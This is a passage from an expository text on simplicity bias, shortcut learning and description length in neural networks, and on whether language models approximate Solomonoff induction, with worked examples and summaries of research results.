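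The third approach fits the experiments best. The ordered networks of Mingard and colleagues did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones, so their bias towards simple functions helps only where it matches the task. This match can be measured. If random weights give the training labels a high probability, or if a network with a short description fits them, a theorem limits the error on new cases from the same source. For the handwritten digits, about 2,000 bits instead of 10,000 were enough for a useful guarantee, subject to the assumption about SGD. Such measurements can explain success on individual datasets, but they do not explain why labels from so many different fields are easy for the same kind of network.

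## When the simpler solution generalises worse, 2020 to 2026

Error bounds for new cases apply only when those cases come from the same source as the training data. People often use networks under other conditions, where a preference for simple functions can lead to the wrong function.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. A much-studied example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally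 often on both backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) gives the numbers of training pictures:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The rule "if there is water, it is a waterbird" is right on 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. If the rule has a 50-bit description, the description-length bound limits its error to about 11% on new pictures from the training source, but the bound does not apply to the test pictures.

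The background rule also compresses the training labels well. Listing a yes-or-no label for each of the 4,795 pictures takes 4,795 bits, while listing the rule's 240 exceptions takes only about 1,370. A rule that recognises the birds themselves gives a shorter total only if its description is less than about 1,370 bits longer than the background rule's. A short description of the labels may therefore leave out the birds, even though people assigned the labels by species, so description length alone cannot show whether a feature determines the label or only accompanies it.

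### Networks that use only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) was an early demonstration of how strong this preference can be. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which several features predict the label, and measured a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from it. In the simplest feature, one class has positive values and the other negative, so a single threshold separates them. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four pieces.

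Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test cases, which breaks its connection with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing, but shuffling all the complex features at once did not change their accuracy, even when there were 249 of them. Yet when the simple feature was removed, the networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and made no errors.

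They found the same with images. Each image joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and swapping the photographs had no effect on their predictions. The photographs were also informative, as a network trained on them alone was right 95.4% of the time.

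In these experiments, ignoring the complex features did not reduce accuracy until conditions changed. In another experiment, it reduced accuracy even on new cases from the same source. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and were right on about 95% of new cases. They had fitted at least 98% of the training cases, so they had apparently memorised some of the noisy ones without learning the complex features. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, solved the problem.

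The networks in these experiments are biased towards few linear pieces, which is different from a bias towards short descriptions, since a short program can describe five alternating bands. With enough data, a learner that minimised total description length would abandon the noisy feature, because encoding its errors would take more bits with every new batch of cases. The last experiment therefore counts against these networks' particular bias more than against minimising description length.

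Shah and colleagues had proved the effect for one simplified dataset, and later work has strengthened the theory. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the early demonstrations used artificial combinations of images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They define features for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias in those networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) concerns a problem in which the true label depends on whether two inputs agree.

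The claim that networks ignore the photographs completely may be too strong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the combined images and examines the top-ranked spectral components of the trained networks. By this measure, networks generally do pick up information from the photographs. Both findings can hold if a network can represent a feature without using it in its predictions.

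### Weakening or strengthening the bias

One way to counter the bias is to train several networks that must differ. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), by Damien Teney and colleagues, penalises networks for having similar input gradients. An input gradient measures how much a change in each pixel would change the output, so the penalty pushes the networks to rely on different parts of the image. Some of them learn more complex features, and the method improved performance under new conditions.

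Someone must still choose among the networks, and the training data cannot help if they all fit it equally well. Teney and colleagues argue that good performance under new conditions always requires information beyond i.i.d. examples, such as data from several environments. Their method does not need this information until after training.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found that weakening the bias can also do harm. They compared SGD, which tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first, with Muon, which learns them all at about the same rate. Muon is newer and has become popular for its speed. The researchers trained networks on MNIST digits with one extra pixel, whose position also revealed the digit, and tested them on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger feature, so SGD learned the shape first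 and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

A second experiment tested whether networks find structure that several tasks share. It used seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, and every pairing required the same mapping from four numbers to four vectors. The network had a separate encoder for each kind of input, a separate decoder for each kind of output, and one shared hidden layer. It saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. With SGD, it learned a simple shared representation with about four independent directions and gave the right outputs for the unseen pairings. With a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the 14 pairings equally well but did badly on the others. Here the bias towards simplicity helped the network generalise to new pairings by producing a simpler latent representation.

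Results for larger image models also depend on how the test images differ from the training images. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the bias in CLIP models, which link pictures with text. In one model, they replaced the ReLU units with smoother ones, which made its output less sensitive to fine detail. After training on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy on newer photographs of the same classes was 90.2% with ReLU units and 92.3% with the best smoother ones. But under an attack that changes pixels slightly to cause errors, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 26.6%. The best amount of smoothing was lower for pictures from wildlife cameras than for CIFAR-10, perhaps because fine detail matters more in the wildlife pictures.

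### How the amount of data changes the simplest solution

These results raise the question of when a network will choose a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that it behaves like a learner that minimises the two-part code of MDL. Averaged over possible training sets of N cases, such a learner chooses the model p that minimises

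L(p) + N · D(p).

L(p) is the model's description length, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with encoding the labels using their true probabilities. Only the second term grows with the amount of data.

Suppose a shortcut model takes 500 bits and has 0.30 excess bits per label, while a robust model takes 2,000 bits and has 0.05. The totals are equal when

500 + 0.30N = 2,000 + 0.05N,

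which gives N = 6,000. With fewer cases, the shortcut gives the shorter total, and with more cases the robust model does.

More data can also lead the learner away from the robust model. Suppose a third model infers where each picture was taken and uses patterns specific to that place. It takes 5,000 bits but has no excess bits.

| Training cases | Shortcut model | Robust model | Place-specific model |
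|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **800** | 2,050 | 5,000 |
| 6,000 | **2,300** | **2,300** | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,500 | **3,000** | 5,000 |
| 60,000 | 18,500 | **5,000** | **5,000** |
| 100,000 | 30,500 | 7,000 | **5,000** |

Above 60,000 cases, the learner chooses the place-specific model, which may fail elsewhere. The robust model is the best choice only between 6,000 and 60,000 cases, a range that Marty and colleagues call the robustness window.

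### Measuring a model by how fast it is learned

Applying this theory to networks requires a value for L(p), which Marty and colleagues estimate by prequential coding. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the method to Philip Dawid's 1984 work and its refinement to Rissanen's work on MDL.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver have the same inputs, untrained network and training procedure, but only the sender knows the labels.

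1. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's probabilities.
2. The receiver decodes the label. Both then train their copies of the network on it, and so obtain the same weights.
3. The sender encodes the next label with the updated network, and they continue in this way to the end.

The length of the message is the total log loss during learning. Afterwards the receiver can train the final network on all the labels, although the sender never transmitted a weight. The message has therefore paid for both the labels and the network. Subtracting the bits that the final network would need for the same labels leaves an estimate of the network's own length, by the same sum as the quick estimate of epiplexity:

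L(p_N) ≈ Σ ( loss when label i arrived − loss of the final network on label i ).

Retraining after every label would take too long, so researchers retrain after each block of labels. Suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 100 take 0.6 and the next 200 take 0.3, while the final network takes 0.1 bits per label. The excess over that final rate is 90 + 50 + 40 = 180 bits, which is the estimated length of the model. A model is simple by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples.

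The network predicts each label before training on it, so its losses indicate how well it does on new cases, as Finzi and colleagues note. Memorising old labels therefore shortens the message only if it helps to predict later ones. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method to encode the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training digits in 4,100 bits, compared with about 199,000 bits to list them directly. The network classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly.

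*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a full description of the data must also include the learning algorithm, which could have the answers built in. The estimated length of that description therefore depends on the choice of learner.

### The test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether a digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments. Lower digits were green and higher ones red in the first environment, and the colours were reversed in the second. Some images also had a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a different set of patterns in each environment.

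In the scenario where more data should help, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, and there were no informative watermarks. Colour alone therefore predicted 75% of the labels, while the digit's shape predicted all of them. Encoding a label takes 0.81 bits with the colour rule and none with a perfect digit rule. As the theory predicts, networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on the digit's shape.

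In the scenario where more data should hurt, both environments were equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, which limited the digit rule to 85% accuracy, or 0.61 bits per label. A network could predict every label correctly by memorising 100 watermarks, 50 from each environment, and using them to interpret the colour, but this would fail in an environment with new watermarks. Reliance on the digit peaked at a moderate amount of data, then fell as networks came to rely on the watermarks.

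To predict these switches, Marty and colleagues first estimated the length of a model for each feature by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative. They then trained new networks on the original data and shuffled each feature in turn to see how much accuracy fell. Making the colours less predictive made the first switch happen earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

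This is strong evidence that the trade-off between fixed and growing penalties describes these networks well, but the setting was narrow. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the features were easy to separate. Real features overlap, and a network may partly use several of them. Even in this simple setting, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

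The length estimates also came from the learning curves of similar networks on the same features, so the result partly shows that a feature which takes many examples to learn alone also takes many when it competes with others. A length estimate that didn't depend on these networks would provide a harder test.

### Tasks that need less smoothness

A simplicity bias can be too strong even without a shortcut or a change of conditions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), by Teney, Jiang and colleagues, tests this by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Earlier work had identified one such function, ReLU, as an important source of the simplicity bias.

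The method searches for a better activation function for each task. It represents the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, which lets it take almost any shape. An inner loop trains a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to reduce the error on held-out data. The researchers then train new networks with the final function and compare them with ReLU networks. They measure a network's complexity by how much its output varies along straight lines between training cases.

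For image classification, the search produced almost no improvement. When it started from ReLU, it found a smooth variant close to one that many networks already use. The researchers suggest that people had already found a nearly optimal function for these tasks by trial and error.

The result changed when the same images were used for regression, with the network outputting the class number as a single value. The next table gives the percentage of answers that were correct after rounding to the nearest class. The last row is the average score on 22 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, with one learned function used for all of them.

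| Task | ReLU | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |
| Algorithmic tasks | 19.9% | 61.5% |

On addition that wraps round at 27, the network with a learned function also reached high accuracy on new cases about ten times faster than the ReLU network. The ReLU network showed "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. The learned functions almost eliminated this delay.

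The third group of tasks was 16 tabular datasets, such as credit records and house prices. ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees on these, but learned activation functions closed the gap. A small change in one column of a table can change the answer abruptly, and the learned functions made such jumps easier to represent. The best level of complexity varied, and the simplest networks did well on some tables.

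Finally, the researchers tested images that combined a digit with a photograph, as Shah and colleagues had done, but with all ten classes. The ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than guessing from the photograph. An activation function chosen for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits.

These experiments used small networks. The search for activation functions also used data from each task, so part of the gain may come from fitting the function to that task. A function learned on house numbers reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 61.0%. On house numbers, networks with equal measured complexity also differed in accuracy, so complexity does not explain the whole improvement. Teney and colleagues accept that the simplicity bias of ordinary networks is "very effective on average".

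Like the effective degree, their measure counts abrupt changes as complex even when a short program describes them. Wrap-around addition, for example, changes abruptly but takes only one line of code. The results are therefore good evidence that ReLU networks can be too smooth for a task, but weaker evidence that short descriptions generalise badly.

### Whether more varied data remove the shortcut

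A defender of simplicity can reply that the shortcut was the simplest solution only because the data left out most counterexamples. In Waterbirds, the background rule needs about 1,370 bits for its exceptions. If half of each kind of bird appeared on each background, the rule would be wrong half the time, and listing its exceptions would take about 4,795 bits, as many as listing the labels. Recognising the birds could then give the shortest description even if it took thousands of bits. In the crossover example, if greater variety raised the shortcut's excess from 0.30 to 0.80 bits per label, the robust model would give the shorter description from 2,000 cases onwards instead of 6,000.

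*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a linear model with one true feature and one shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of the cases, the model favours it when

shortcut strength × (2α − 1) > true feature's strength.

The shortcut has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the true feature at 95% agreement, but more than five times as strong at 60% agreement. Tests on artificial data matched this condition.

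Earlier training on other data can also help. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already seen many environments needs fewer additional bits for the robust model. In the crossover example, if earlier training reduced the robust model from 2,000 bits to 800, the robust model would overtake the shortcut at 1,200 cases.

The reply is convincing when the new data vary in the right respect. Collecting more pictures with the same 95% pattern would not make the background less predictive, and in the watermark experiment, more data of the same kind made the networks rely less on the digit. The people collecting the data therefore need some idea of which regularities will fail in use. If they vary the backgrounds but take all the waterbird pictures with one camera and all the landbird pictures with another, they replace one possible shortcut with another that can't be detected from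 the training labels.

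## Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, 2023 to 2026

Large language models learn from far more varied data than the image networks in the shortcut experiments, and their training objective is a code length. Some researchers therefore think these models roughly approximate Solomonoff's universal predictor. If they do, the theorems about this predictor might help explain why a single model can translate, write programs and do mathematics.

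### Why training to predict is training to compress

A language model gives a probability to every possible next symbol, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the log loss on real text. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses these probabilities to compress text into a file whose length almost equals the total log loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how arithmetic coding narrows an interval of numbers step by step.

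Suppose a sender wants to transmit the text "aba" in a two-letter alphabet. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model assigns the first "a" a probability of 1/2, so the sender keeps the lower half, from 0 to 0.5. The model then assigns "b" a probability of 1/4, so the sender keeps the top quarter of that interval, from 0.375 to 0.5. The last "a" has a probability of 1/2, which leaves 0.375 to 0.4375. These are the numbers whose binary digits after the point begin with 0110, so the sender transmits 0110. The receiver runs the same model, works out the same intervals and reads off the letters.

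The three log losses are 1, 2 and 1 bits, which add up to the message's length of 4 bits. When an interval does not line up exactly with binary digits, the message is less than two bits longer than the total log loss, however long the text. Reducing the log loss therefore shortens the compressed file.

The conversion also works in the other direction. If adding an "a" to a text makes its compressed file three bits longer and adding a "b" makes it one bit longer, the compressor in effect assigns "b" four times the probability of "a".

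None of this involves short programs yet. A model's log loss on new text measures, in bits, how well it generalises, but does not explain why. An explanation based on description length also has to count the bits needed to describe the model.

### Compression rates with and without the model

Delétang and colleagues used the language model Chinchilla to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla dates from 2022, has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. For comparison, they trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

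| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Small transformer, counting its weights | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its weights | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

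(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Chinchilla beat the specialised programs on images and speech even though it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time. Its weights stayed fixed, so it must have learned the regularities of each piece while processing it, which is called in-context learning.

Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is why the last row is so high. Chinchilla compresses text further than LZMA2 does, by 14.7% of the original size, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to save as much space as its weights take up. The small transformer beats LZMA2 on text even with its weights included, but it more than doubles the size of images and speech. Chinchilla was more versatile, but far too large for the data in this experiment. Delétang and colleagues also found that, for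 each amount of data, there is a model size beyond which a larger model increases the combined size of the weights and compressed data.

Prequential coding would avoid sending the weights, because the receiver could train the same network. But the receiver would need Chinchilla's training text to do so, and the message would have to include that text unless the receiver already had it. The low rates in the table are best read as Chinchilla's performance on unfamiliar data, given what it had already learned.

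Later work related compression to other abilities. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) used trained language models to compress outside texts, and noted that a complete code would strictly need to include the model's weights. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites their work for a correlation between compression and performance on other tasks. A correlation across models can't show that better compression causes better performance, since larger models with better training data may improve at both.

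### Training on the output of random programs

A more direct way to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is to train a network on the output of random programs, the kind of data that defines the predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues did this, training networks to predict the output one symbol at a time.

The tiny machine from the earlier example, which writes coin flips, endless ones or nothing, shows why this should work. Of 4,096 random inputs, about 2,048 produce coin flips and 512 produce only ones. On average, two of the coin-flip sequences begin with ten ones, and one of those continues with an eleventh. So 514 sequences begin with ten ones, and 513 of them continue with an eleventh. A network trained on these sequences has the lowest log loss if it gives an eleventh one a probability of 513/514, which is exactly the universal prior's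 prediction for this machine. The network doesn't have to search through programs when it predicts, because the search has in effect taken place during training.

For a universal machine, the same argument requires unlimited data, a network that can represent the answer and a training method that finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues also had to limit each program to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. They proved that changing the programs' probabilities still gives a universal prior under mild conditions, including that every program has a nonzero probability. Choosing better probabilities increased the share of interesting programs 137-fold.

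They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Besides random programs, they used two other sources of data:

- **Markov sources.** The chance of each bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. A known method, context tree weighting, predicts such sequences as well as possible by averaging over all the ways the dependence might work. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close or matched it.
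- **Algorithmic tasks.** Networks learned 15 tasks at once, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

For random programs, nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it from the length of the program behind each sequence, after removing useless instructions. All the networks had losses below this limit, though the limit is loose. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

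After training on random programs, transformers were slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs improved most on Markov sources. But in both sets of tests, transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Solomonoff's theorem has no such limit on length, so matching the ideal predictor on short sequences is not enough for a model to have the same guarantee.

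### Learning which programs to run

Most random programs produce nothing worth learning, so Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, use a generator network to write programs for a learner network. Both networks start with random weights. In each round, a universal machine runs the generator's programs and the learner trains to predict their output. The generator then receives a reward for programs that suit the learner's current stage.

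Cowsik and colleagues compare the change in the learner's weights needed to better predict a new sequence with the change that occurred over the second half of training so far. The reward is high if the needed change is large and lies along the same line as the past change. Sequences the learner has mastered earn little because they require almost no change, and noise earns little because it requires changes in unrelated directions. Rewarding difficulty would fail because a program can make any sequence harder to predict by adding random symbols. The idea comes from Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, though the researchers chose this formula after trying several.

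They tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. (They did use some real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.) As the amount of computation C increased, the loss on each kind of data fell roughly as

loss = E + A · C^(−α),

where E is the level that the loss approaches, and A and α are constants for that kind of data. Training on programs from a fixed universal prior, which favours short programs, improved the loss much more slowly. The generator first wrote a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. After a few examples in its context, the learner could also reverse strings almost perfectly, and the model trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of such learning.

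Another comparison tested self-play against artificial grammars, a hand-designed source of nested patterns. The grammars gave better results on text and code, while self-play, the more general source of data, did better on images, music and speech. All the self-play models had fewer than 25 million weights, so it is not known whether the trend continues at the scale of ordinary language models. Cowsik and colleagues add that self-play cannot supply facts about the world.

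In a related method, a language model rewrites the program that generates the training data. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) score each rewrite by training a network on its output and then on real text or code. With the best programs, networks needed 9–33% less of this later training to match the results from hand-designed data. Because the scores depend on real data, the experiments test whether program-generated data are useful more than whether a learner can learn without real data.

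### What being nearly right guarantees

Even in the best case, a trained network only approximates the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for such an approximation. Let η be the network's expected extra log loss relative to the exact mixture, in bits over a whole sequence drawn from that mixture. They prove that the network's total squared error, averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights, is at most η · ln 2 higher than the mixture's. If η is 0.01 bits, the increase is at most 0.007.

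For a single source, the result can be far worse. If the source has weight w, the bound on the network's total squared error is proportional to

log₂(1/w) + η/w.

The exact mixture has only the first term. The second term can be enormous for a rare source, and Li and Teng show that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

Suppose the mixture gives the opening of some sequence a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A network predicts as the mixture does, except after this opening, when it guesses at random for the next 10,485 symbols. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, but the opening is rare, so the expected extra loss is only 0.01 bits. If the true source always produces this sequence, however, the errors add up to more than 5,000. For a source with a 20-bit program, the exact mixture's total error would be at most about 14. A network with an almost perfect average loss can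 therefore still be useless on a particular task.

This matters for the hope that Solomonoff's bound protects networks from distribution shift. The argument for that hope is simple: the bound does not require i.i.d. data, so a close enough approximation should also cope when conditions change. Li and Teng prove a version of this for a new mix of sources in which no source is more than C times as common as in training. Compared with an ideal predictor that knows the new mix, the network's additional error is at most

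ln 2 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(Cη) )².

If the new mix consists only of tasks that made up a thousandth of the training mix, C is 1,000. With η = 0.01, the additional error is at most about 28, compared with 7 for the exact mixture. If those tasks had made up a tenth of the training mix, with the same η, the limit would be about 3. This supports adding examples of rare but important tasks to the training data.

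The guarantee does not cover a source that had no weight in training, because C would then be infinite. It also assumes that the learner sees the correct symbol after every prediction. A bird classifier usually gets no such correction when the backgrounds change, so it can repeat the same mistake on every picture. The theorem therefore offers little protection against shortcuts in image networks unless the training data include enough cases where those shortcuts fail.

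### Whether ordinary training leads to the universal prior

Language models train mostly on human text, not on the output of random programs. Young and Witbrock (2025) nevertheless proposed modelling transformers as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025) went further and argued that reducing the ordinary training loss approximates the Solomonoff prior.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe Wan and Mei's argument. Wan and Mei construct programs that print a text and contain a trained model, the text's arithmetic code and a random seed. These are valid programs for a universal machine, so they contribute to M(x), the text's universal probability. Training shortens the arithmetic codes, which increases the contribution.

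The difficulty is that this gives only a lower limit on M(x). If q is the model's probability distribution and its program has ℓ(q) bits, then

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

So M does as well as the model, apart from the bits needed to describe the model. This doesn't show that the model does nearly as well as M, because a program that gives every symbol the same probability also satisfies the inequality. Zenil and colleagues note that a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that the model's programs already contribute nearly all of M, which is the point in dispute.

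Their own argument starts from the training loss. With unlimited data, a model achieves the lowest possible log loss by reproducing the probabilities in its training data, whatever these are. The loss does not reward short programs. If "ones until position 11, then zeros" is 512 times as common in the training data as "all ones", the best predictor expects a zero after ten ones, although the program for "all ones" is shorter. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, the preference for short programs came from the program generator.

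This refutes the claim that the loss alone is enough, but a model might still acquire a preference for simplicity in another way. Human text may contain simple patterns more often than complicated ones, and experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that architecture also matters when data is limited. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn to approximate universal prediction. They think some recent systems from frontier developers, including Fable and Astra, are better candidates because these systems combine networks with symbolic computation.

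### Observations that could decide the question

A language model could compress data well without approximating Solomonoff induction, because many compressors use only frequencies and repetitions. Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that are equally random by such statistical measures but come from programs of different lengths.

Suppose the first 31 bits of a sequence are chosen by coin flips, and each later bit is 1 exactly when the bits 28 and 31 places before it differ. Over 1,000 bits, a predictor that counts which bits tend to follow the last ten would do little better than guessing, with a total log loss of about 1,000 bits. A mixture over programs would lose perhaps 100 bits in all, to cover the 31 starting bits and a short description of the rule, and then predict almost perfectly. If a language model learned the rule from its context, it would be using more than local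 frequencies. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a learner with limited computation may not find the rule, as with the output of a cryptographic generator.

Another test checks for a guarantee that every universal mixture must have. The Krichevsky–Trofimov code predicts each symbol from how often it has occurred so far, much like Laplace's rule. By dominance, a universal mixture needs at most a constant number of bits more than this code. If the code has a weight of 10% in the mixture, that constant is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

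Zenil and colleagues report this test for 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median was 36.5 bits behind, and the worst was 128 bits behind. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits, while others kept falling further behind. The models also put probability on symbols that the sequences never contained. A model that keeps putting 5% of its probability on such symbols loses about 19 bits over 256 symbols, whereas a universal mixture would learn which symbols to expect.

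These results count against the stronger claim for most of the models tested. They are less decisive for the best three, whose loss levels off at 7 to 13 bits, as expected from a mixture that gives the code a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. The prior of a different reference machine could include such a weight. No finite test can rule out every universal prior, because some machine's prior will always match the model's predictions up to the length tested. The claim is testable only if it names a machine or at least limits the constant.

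In a smaller experiment in the same paper, favouring shorter programs made predictions less accurate. The task was to predict 64 bits after seeing 16, when the true rule was one of 11,250 candidates. A mixture that gave equal weight to all candidates consistent with the 16 bits was right 74.8% of the time, while a mixture weighted by program length was right 65.4% of the time. Both beat a transformer trained only on those 16 bits, which reached 54.4%, so having the right list of candidates evidently helped. The transformer's poor result reveals little about language models, which have already learned from vast amounts of text.

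### Which universal prior a model approximates

Sterkenburg argues that the approximation claim is uninformative as a description, because every computable predictor approximates some universal prior. For example, one predictor always gives both values of the next bit a probability of one half. One can design a universal machine that has a one-bit code for this predictor and needs at least 1,000 bits for any other program. Approximating that machine's prior by running only programs shorter than 1,000 bits then gives the same predictor. Raising the limit would improve the approximation, but this is true of any other starting point too.

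The usual reply is that the choice of machine hardly matters, because any two exact universal predictors converge to the truth on every computable source, and so to each other. Neth's dilemma is that nobody can run the exact predictors, and their computable approximations need not converge.

For example, on the sequence 101010… that Putnam's procedure produces against Laplace's rule, the rule keeps giving the next bit a probability of about one half or less. A predictor that includes the alternating pattern among its hypotheses soon becomes almost certain of each next bit. Both predictors are computable, and by Sterkenburg's argument both approximate some universal prior. Yet they never agree on this sequence, however much data they see, because Laplace's rule has no hypothesis that fits it.

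Li and Teng's theorem shows that the choice of machine can also become more expensive when a predictor is only approximate. Suppose that switching machines changes program lengths by at most c bits. For the exact mixture, the average additional error on sources weighted by the other machine is at most proportional to c. For a network trained on the first machine's mixture, the bound is proportional to

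c + 4^c · η.

With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is over 10,000. This is only an upper bound, so the actual value may be much smaller. But for a trained network, the theorem no longer gives a reason to think that the choice of machine is harmless.

The dilemma is weaker when both approximations include the true source, because both then converge to it. The variant of the speed prior that Filan and colleagues studied is also computable, and its average error tends to zero for every source in their polynomial-time class. A defender can therefore keep a useful form of convergence by giving up the claim to cover all computable sources. How much the claim about language models then explains depends on which sources the model covers, which has to be determined by experiment.

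### An ideal that nobody can reach

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for methods of induction, even though no program can carry it out. Sterkenburg compares this with ideal epistemology, which studies standards of reasoning that people can approach but cannot fully meet. Ebtekar and colleagues defend their own version of the theory as such an ideal, and they think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. On this view, larger models and longer computations bring AI closer to an ideal whose properties are already known.

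Sterkenburg replies that Solomonoff induction gives researchers little guidance as an ideal. They cannot use it to decide which universal prior to aim for, or to tell which of two computable approximations will do better on limited data. Every approximation also lacks the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He argues that the ideal is then reduced to roughly the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and that it would be more useful to study which biases a learner has and which data they suit.

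Solomonoff induction is unreachable in practice, but it can still be a useful baseline if we can measure how far a model is from it. For Markov sources, Grau-Moya and colleagues computed the best possible predictor and showed that a transformer matched it. For random programs, they had only a loose bound on the best possible performance. Nobody knows the true source of human text or how unpredictable it is, so we can't tell from a model's log loss how far it is from optimal.

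The self-play experiments support both sides. Cowsik and colleagues took from the theory a space of programs that contains every computable pattern, and networks trained in that space learned to predict real data they had never seen. But favouring short programs was a poor way to choose which ones to run. The improvement came from measuring what a particular network could learn at that point, which is not part of Solomonoff's theory because its ideal learner has unlimited time.
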